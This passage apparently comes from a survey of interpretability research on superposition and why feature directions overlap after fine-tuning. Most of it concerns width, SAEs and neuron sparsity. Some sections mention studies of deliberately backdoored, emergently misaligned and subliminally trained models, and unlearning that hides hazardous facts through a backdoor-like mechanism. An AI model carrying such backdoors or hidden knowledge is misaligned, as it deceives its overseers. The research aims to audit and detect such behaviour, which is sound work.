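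The model's width is an even weaker explanation for a rise in overlap, because fine-tuning does not change the width. Fine-tuning could raise the bound only by adding features, and doubling their number to 32,768 would raise it only from 0.0193 to 0.0201.

Limited width can still matter, partly because small overlaps add up. If 100 active features of strength 1 each have a cosine of 0.02 or −0.02 with some direction, with random signs, they typically shift the reading along it by about 0.2. In a full layer, a feature that becomes more important can also push two unrelated features together, as in the earlier example with three features in two dimensions. To find out whether limited width caused a particular rise in overlap, researchers need to know what would have happened in a wider model.

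### Experiments that change the width

Features overlap less on average as models get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. When a network represented all its features, the mean squared cosine between the more common ones fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the width. Rarer features overlapped more. Treating each token as a feature, the researchers found the same 1/d pattern in the output matrices of four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

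Random directions follow the same rule, since their mean squared cosine is exactly 1/d. Overlap between related features also barely changes the average. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, and each token has a cosine of 0.5 with ten related tokens. Those ten add only 10 × 0.25/50,000 = 0.00005 to an average of about 1/4,096, or 0.00024. So a model could follow the rule fairly well even if every token had ten close neighbours that no amount of extra width would separate.

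Width does not determine how many features a network represents. In toy networks with 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues kept the width and the data the same and changed only the weight decay. With strong decay, a network represented about as many features as it had dimensions. With little decay, or with a term that pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, it represented nearly all 1,000 features.

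A model can also use extra width to represent more features instead of separating the ones it already represents. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that a narrow toy network represents only some of its features and gradually adds the rest as its width grows. Its loss falls in inverse proportion to the width only after it represents all of them. Two models of different widths may therefore show similar overlap even if crowding causes the overlap in both.

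Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, relieve crowding by adding neurons to a network without adding weights. In their main task, the network receives a list of true or false values and must detect whether all four values in any one of several groups are true. Each group counts as a feature. They split every neuron into two or four parts, divide its incoming connections among them, and remove the smallest weights to keep the number of non-zero weights the same. They then continue training both the split network and an unsplit copy.

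With eight groups and eight neurons, the unsplit network reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised this to 88.7 per cent, and splits that kept each group's inputs together raised it to 99.4 per cent. Splitting also increased allocated capacity across experiments with different numbers of neurons, and larger gains in capacity went with larger gains in accuracy.

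Even random splits reduce collisions between features. Two features can collide in a neuron if all eight of their inputs connect to it. When each neuron is split in two, each part receives a random half of the inputs, so the chance that all eight reach a given part is about 1/2⁸. There are twice as many neurons after the split, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 2⁷, or 128.

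The fall in cosine similarity that Kong and colleagues report is less informative. They measure it between the weight vectors of neurons, not between features, and two parts of the same neuron share no inputs, so their cosine is zero by construction. The experiments also changed more than the number of neurons. A control network with the same number of neurons and non-zero weights, but without separate inputs for the parts, generally did worse. The experiments are good evidence that crowding causes interference in small networks with too few neurons. The benefit of splitting neurons shrank as the original network became wider, unless the number of features grew too, and the study did not test transformers.

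In narrow versions of Prieto and colleagues' word network, the twelve months overlapped with one another, as did the first ten Roman numerals, and both groups kept their natural order. In a wider version, the months were almost at right angles to one another, while the Roman numerals still overlapped. The months occurred together in the text as often as before, so co-occurrence alone had not forced them to overlap. But limited width alone cannot explain why January had been close to February rather than to an unrelated word.

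The reconstruction of some words depended on this overlap. The network could barely recover "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it.

### Overlap with room to spare

Features can also seem to overlap when the model has a dimension for each of them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit of SAE research methods, repeated the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, including a case with 20 features in 20 dimensions. The best solution in that case gives every feature its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of the features appeared to be in superposition when each was absent from 95 per cent of inputs, and about 82 per cent when each was absent from 99 per cent, but no features appeared to be in superposition after 8,000 steps.

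The overlap remained because training was unfinished. Training normally starts from random directions, and 20 random directions in 20 dimensions have an average allocated capacity of only about one half, so the features overlap at first and training has to separate them. A rare feature seldom produces an update, so its vector takes longer to reach its final position.

The 82 per cent figure may overstate the overlap. Bal computes capacity with a formula that is correct only for vectors of length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others, but with a squared length of 1.2, would score 0.83 and count as superposed. The same formula explains an impossible result elsewhere in the audit, where each of 40 features in 20 dimensions appears to have its own dimension. Either way, the apparent superposition disappeared with more training, so a lack of dimensions did not cause it.

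Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so most of its features no longer overlap the way random directions do. But a short run on narrow data could still disturb features that are rare in that data, then provide few updates to correct them. A rise in cosine similarity between features after such a run may be temporary.

Overlap can also remain after training in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and colleagues on this effect, called incidental polysemanticity. The random starting weights may favour the same neuron for two features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep both features there. If each feature uses only that neuron, their vectors lie along the same axis, with a cosine of 1 or −1. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

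A neuron can respond to several meanings without representing overlapping features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the texts that activate such a neuron may all contain the same word form. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may only be detecting the word "bank".

Shared updates, like those in the feature-reader model of Masip and colleagues, are another source of overlap that needs no scarcity.

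### Positions that carry meaning

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the exact positions of features matter. If features overlapped only because they lacked space, any arrangement with equally small cosines would work as well. The essay's main example is that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Its emphasis is on the days being in the right order, since similarity between weekdays would not be surprising on its own.

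Seven directions evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours, −0.22 with the directions two places away and −0.90 with those three places away. The days of the week can be assigned to these directions in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. All 360 have the same set of cosines and the same capacities, so counting dimensions can't explain why models learn the only one that follows the order of the week.

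The essay also proposes a thought experiment about a copy of a model's activation space in which the same features are active on the same inputs, but each feature has a new, nearly orthogonal direction chosen at random. If superposition alone explained how features are arranged, the copy would be as useful to the model as the original. Apollo Research expects it to be much less useful but does not test this in the essay.

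More recent work traces the order to the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The table of these frequencies therefore stays the same if every month moves forward by one place. The main patterns in a table with this symmetry are waves that go around the year. If a model keeps only the two strongest patterns, a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, month m has the coordinates

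(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

The twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order. At moderate width, the circle persisted even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months. They attribute this to an underlying variable, such as the time of year, that also affects which other words appear near each month. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere.

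This weakens the claim that the circle lies outside superposition, because the essay allows the superposition hypothesis to take account of correlations between features. It also strengthens the case that limited width is not the full explanation, since width influences how many patterns a model can keep but the data determines what those patterns are.

Correlations in the data do not explain every meaningful shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. They used 1,000 cities, and each pair appeared only once, so the data had no correlations. The network still arranged the cities as a map. When the researchers kept only the two directions that encoded the cities' coordinates, accuracy was 93 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the whole network. When they removed those two directions, accuracy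 fell to 22 per cent.

In this network, nearby cities have similar vectors because they have similar coordinates. The network mostly used two features, one for each coordinate, so counting each city as a feature would wrongly suggest that 1,000 features were competing for space. Two latents in a language model could likewise have a high cosine similarity because they share simpler features.

### Overlaps that recur

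Different training runs should produce overlap between the same pairs of features if the data determines the overlap, and between different pairs if features overlap only because the model is too narrow to keep them separate. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a test in small networks. For each type of data, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starts and correlated their tables of cosines between features. The average correlation was 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 to 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated in a global pattern. The difference came from the data, since the widths and numbers of features were the same.

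In real language models, even apparently unrelated features may overlap consistently. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents from two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. It collected 459,229 pairs of latents that had a cosine above 0.4, unrelated descriptions and a similar pair in the other model. One example links locations with data types in programming languages. Two language models judged the pairs, and at least one of them found a plausible indirect connection in only 27.7 per cent of cases.

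Some of these overlaps also seemed to carry over to larger Llama and Gemma models. Text associated with the overlapping latents made words about the target topic more likely, but the effect was small, and it was unclear for several topics. For locations in Llama-3.1 70B, target words entered the top 30 predictions 28 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for random text. Gong and colleagues, who presented the work at ICLR in 2026, conclude that superposition is not random.

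The result is evidence against purely arbitrary packing, but the pairs may not reflect overlap between the networks' own features. SAEs mix features that occur together, so similar text could produce the same mixtures in both models. Each layer also has more than 500 million possible pairs of latents, so some matches will occur by chance. Repeating the search with the latents paired at random would show how many.

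### Atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proposed in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that related latents overlap because SAEs are too small or too sparse. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, which they call atoms. The atoms don't have to be at right angles. If the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active directions, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active directions on some inputs.

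An SAE usually has too few latents to include every atom. According to the theory, it learns the most common atoms first, and larger SAEs learn more atoms. The researchers suggest that the other latents are "molecules", combinations of several atoms. Two molecules that share an atom overlap even if the atoms do not.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had a counterpart in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

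The most relevant result concerns 22 latents for words that begin with "a", including separate latents for "ap" and "ad". The median cosine between pairs of these latents was 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 latents and 0.008 in one with about 131,000. Both SAEs were trained on the same 3,072-dimensional embedding model, so the model's width cannot explain the difference.

The larger SAE also had 128 latents active at once instead of 64, so its size may not be the main reason. In a related test, the broad latent for "a" no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. This agrees with the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that too low an L0 makes latents overlap. Nobody has repeated the comparison on the residual stream of a language model, where most research on fine-tuning takes place.

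The low cosine in the larger SAE does not prove that the model's own features are at right angles. When a specific feature c never occurs without a general feature p, the SAE has a choice of dictionaries. If the features have strengths t and s, then

tp + sc = (t + λs)p + s(c − λp)

for any λ. When λ is zero or more, both sides describe the same activation with the same number of active latents, none of them negative.

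For example, let p, u₁ and u₂ be unit vectors at right angles, and suppose two specific features have directions 0.5p + u₁ and 0.5p + u₂. Their cosine is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. With λ = 0.5, an SAE can use u₁ and u₂ instead, which have a cosine of 0. If fine-tuning increases the shared part of both features from 0.5p to p, their cosine rises to 0.5. The SAE can still use u₁ and u₂, now with λ = 1, and the only change is that the latent for p becomes more active. Even a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 may therefore depend on which of two equally accurate dictionaries the SAE learns.

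### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true of the same pair of features, as they were for the months. For each explanation, the table lists an observation that would support it as the cause of a rise in cosine between two features after fine-tuning, and the main complication.

| Explanation | Observation that would single it out | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Limited width | The same fine-tuning raises the cosine less in wider models that represent the same features | Wider models may represent more features |
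| Related meaning | The same pairs move together from every random start, and the rise changes when the researcher changes how often the two properties occur together | SAE latents can overlap because of the same co-occurrence |
| Unfinished training | The rise disappears with longer training on the same data | Longer training may also move features for other reasons |
| Shared or low-rank updates | Both features gain the same component, and subtracting it restores the old cosine | Related features also tend to receive similar updates |
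| The SAE | The rise also appears when the researcher retrains the SAE on the original model, or disappears with a larger dictionary or a different L0 | A larger SAE can assign a real shared component to a separate latent |

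## The argument that networks do not rely on superposition

The limited-width explanation assumes that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for this. Cammarata had helped find some of that evidence and had believed it. The essay is mostly about neurons, while most studies of fine-tuning examine the residual stream, so its conclusions don't necessarily apply to them.

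### The image model InceptionV1

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the field's standard test case. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and superposition seemed to explain why. On this account, a network that has too few neurons represents unrelated features with the same ones, because those features rarely interfere with each other.

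Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools for studying neurons, which made those layers look even less coherent. To test this, Cammarata retrained the model with the kind of architectural changes researchers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons cannot by itself explain why the original was hard to interpret.

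Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which the larger ones divided into neurons for specific cars. This is partly consistent with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which merged dense features into a single direction when they always occurred together. But the toy model also represented unrelated features in shared dimensions, and Cammarata reports no sign of that.

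The other evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination, and knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example. Losing this example weakens the case for superposition in image models but does not show that superposition is absent.

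### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative explanation for neurons with several meanings is "recursive generalization". A neuron starts with one meaning and, as training continues, picks up related meanings, then meanings related to those. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last meanings look unrelated, but each step has a reason. Under superposition, by contrast, the choice of which features share a neuron would be nearly arbitrary.

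People can find associations between almost any two things after the fact, so a plausible explanation of a trained neuron is weaker evidence than observations of the neuron during training. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they came to respond to things related to what they already responded to.

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently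 unrelated activations predicted that the next word would be "boat", which the scoring tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

### Tests on Qwen3.6

In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues study the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The neurons here are the hidden units of the model's feedforward layers. Each one reads the residual stream h along two directions, g and u, and adds a multiple of a single output vector w:

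a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

contribution to the residual stream = aw

The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. The first factor therefore acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u·h determines whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it.

The first test examined sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many feedforward blocks, or experts. The researchers kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 per cent.

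The paper next traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The paper includes baselines that use random directions, which are important because a method that finds a few tidy modes for any direction would reveal little about neurons.

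Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested how well it predicted the neuron's behaviour. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy, since a judge given the description "Colorado" only has to separate passages about Colorado from passages about nearly anything else. In a more demanding simulation test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

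An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE latents. Previous comparisons had underestimated how sparse neurons are because they measured the feedforward layer's output, after the neurons' contributions had been added together.

### How far the sparsity result extends

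*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the sparsity test on 23 open models. It measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons it must keep falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

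Across the 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, that is an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer. Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have L0 targets of 10 to 150 at each layer. The two counts aren't equivalent, since an SAE describes the accumulated residual stream and leaves part of it unexplained. Still, neurons that are individually clear can add up to a very complicated computation.

In a mixture-of-experts model, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of neurons kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent, or 12 per cent if all the neurons compete for places together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective partly because each expert receives only certain tokens. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This has not been tested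 on the Goodfire model.

The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters, another LessWrong contributor, asks for tests on unusual inputs, such as nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Such tests are relevant to fine-tuning because a backdoor trigger is an unusual input by design. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations in ordinary text could miss what the neuron does when the trigger appears.

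### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Neurons can each have a single clear meaning even if the residual stream is in superposition. Suppose three neurons each respond to one property and write to the residual stream along three different directions in the same plane. Each neuron is interpretable, but the three features share two dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction, because it defines superposition by comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions, regardless of how many meanings each neuron has.

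This problem is smaller in InceptionV1, because each layer's neurons are also the coordinates that the next layer reads. A transformer's neurons write to a much narrower shared space. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, all of which write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 3.5 output vectors per dimension in one layer and 112 in the whole model, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles. However, the Welch bound only requires the largest overlap within a layer to be at least about 0.013. There could also be far fewer features than neurons, because several neurons may write the same feature.

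Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary in the residual stream, and that compressing features everywhere would produce too much noise, which would probably not be worth correcting. Linsefors also cites results from VPD, Goodfire's method for breaking a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

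A rough calculation supports the concern about noise. Suppose that the 4,600 neurons needed per layer in the largest Gemma 3 model were equally active and wrote along random directions in its 5,376 dimensions. The combined interference from a single layer would typically shift the reading along any other direction by √(4,600/5,376), or 0.93 times the strength of one neuron's signal. Real activations are very unequal, which reduces the interference, but the output vectors probably aren't random either.

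Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect dictionary of features, every feature must write and read through the narrow residual stream. If an earlier feature writes along w and a later one reads along r, the connection between them is r·w, which is seldom exactly zero even if the features are unrelated. They call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model.

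Their group had earlier seen that many of these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together. If fine-tuning made the two features active together, the earlier one would start sending unwanted input to the later one, even though neither direction had moved.

Even within Goodfire, the claim about neurons does not extend to the whole network. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that the feedforward layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects the residual stream to need a different tool.

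### One neuron, two contexts

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program, both published on 23 November 2026, examine what neurons output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The contexts are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name.

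They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Fine-tuning can have side effects even when a neuron's output is clear. If training on security text turned the John neuron's output vector towards another word, the model might also become worse at naming the author of the Gospel. Training on one subject can therefore affect another through a shared neuron, even if their features are at right angles everywhere else.

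### Fine-tuning compared neuron by neuron

The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), applies the same approach to fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned open-weight model with the same neuron in its base version. Their test models were deliberately trained to have problems: backdoors, emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They look for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They also build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights.

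Their results on unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge, are consistent with reuse. They studied public models trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the facts rather than remove them, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor.

Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning is easier than comparing SAE latents, because neuron k in the original model is still neuron k in the fine-tuned one. Researchers can compute cos(wₖ, wₖ′) directly from the weights, without having to match latents or account for the SAEs' random initialization. In Prasanth K's experiments on Gemma-2-9B, LoRA modified only the attention matrices, so every feedforward neuron kept the same output vector. Any change in what those neurons contributed must have come from changes in their activations.

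Some reuse is expected, since fine-tuning starts from the original neurons and usually changes the weights only a little. The more informative result is that the neurons behind the new behaviour already had a related function. This result doesn't depend on a dictionary, and it agrees with the conclusion Galichin and colleagues reached in *Feature Drift* using frozen SAEs. However, the models were trained to show narrow behaviours, so the finding may not hold for long post-training that teaches many skills.

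The overlap measured by SAEs can change even when fine-tuning reuses existing neurons. Suppose two properties each activate their own neuron, and both activate a third. If fine-tuning makes the shared neuron respond more strongly to both properties, their combined directions move closer together. In an SAE with one latent for each property, the two latents would then overlap more, even though no neuron's output direction has changed.

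Small changes in many neurons can have a similar effect. Suppose that each of two properties activates its own set of 100 neurons, all with strength 1, and that the 200 output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If fine-tuning adds 0.05 units of the same new direction to every output vector, each vector still has a cosine of 0.999 with its original. But the sum of each property's output vectors, which had length 10, gains 5 units in the new direction. The cosine between the two sums rises from 0 to 25/125 = 0.2. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would show almost no change, so it cannot replace measurements of the residual stream.

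### Claims about fine-tuning that depend on superposition

Linsefors expects superposition to be rare among feedforward neurons but common in the residual stream. If so, the argument does not affect most claims about fine-tuning, because they concern the residual stream, where features can still compete for capacity.

If superposition is rare in the residual stream as well, the explanations based on scarce dimensions fail, because a feature that grows stronger would not have to push others together and limited width could not force two features to overlap. Overlap would also do less lasting damage, because later layers could usually separate the features with a linear readout. For two features of length 1 with cosine c, the readout that separates them exactly has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.02 when c is 0.2 and 1.15 when c is 0.5. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 would therefore make the reading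 only about 13 per cent more sensitive to other noise, once the later layers had adjusted.

Rotation, fading, readout mismatch and the overlap that comes from shared updates can all occur without superposition. Researchers have also changed a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction, as with refusal and the toxic persona. Those results do not rely on superposition either, because they depend on what the direction does and not on how many others share the space.

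If networks do not rely on superposition, part of the spillover account of emergent misalignment would still hold. Its formula requires only that the trained direction overlaps with a harmful one, and related features can overlap even in a layer with enough dimensions to keep them separate. However, Minegishi and colleagues attribute this overlap to superposition, so they would need a different explanation, such as shared meaning or neurons used for both subjects.

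If networks do not rely on superposition, SAE measurements would be harder to trust. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions must have overlapping decoder directions, even if the model's features are all orthogonal. In that case, all of the overlap would come from the SAE, so it would be even more important to check any rise in overlap after fine-tuning against an SAE retrained on the original model.
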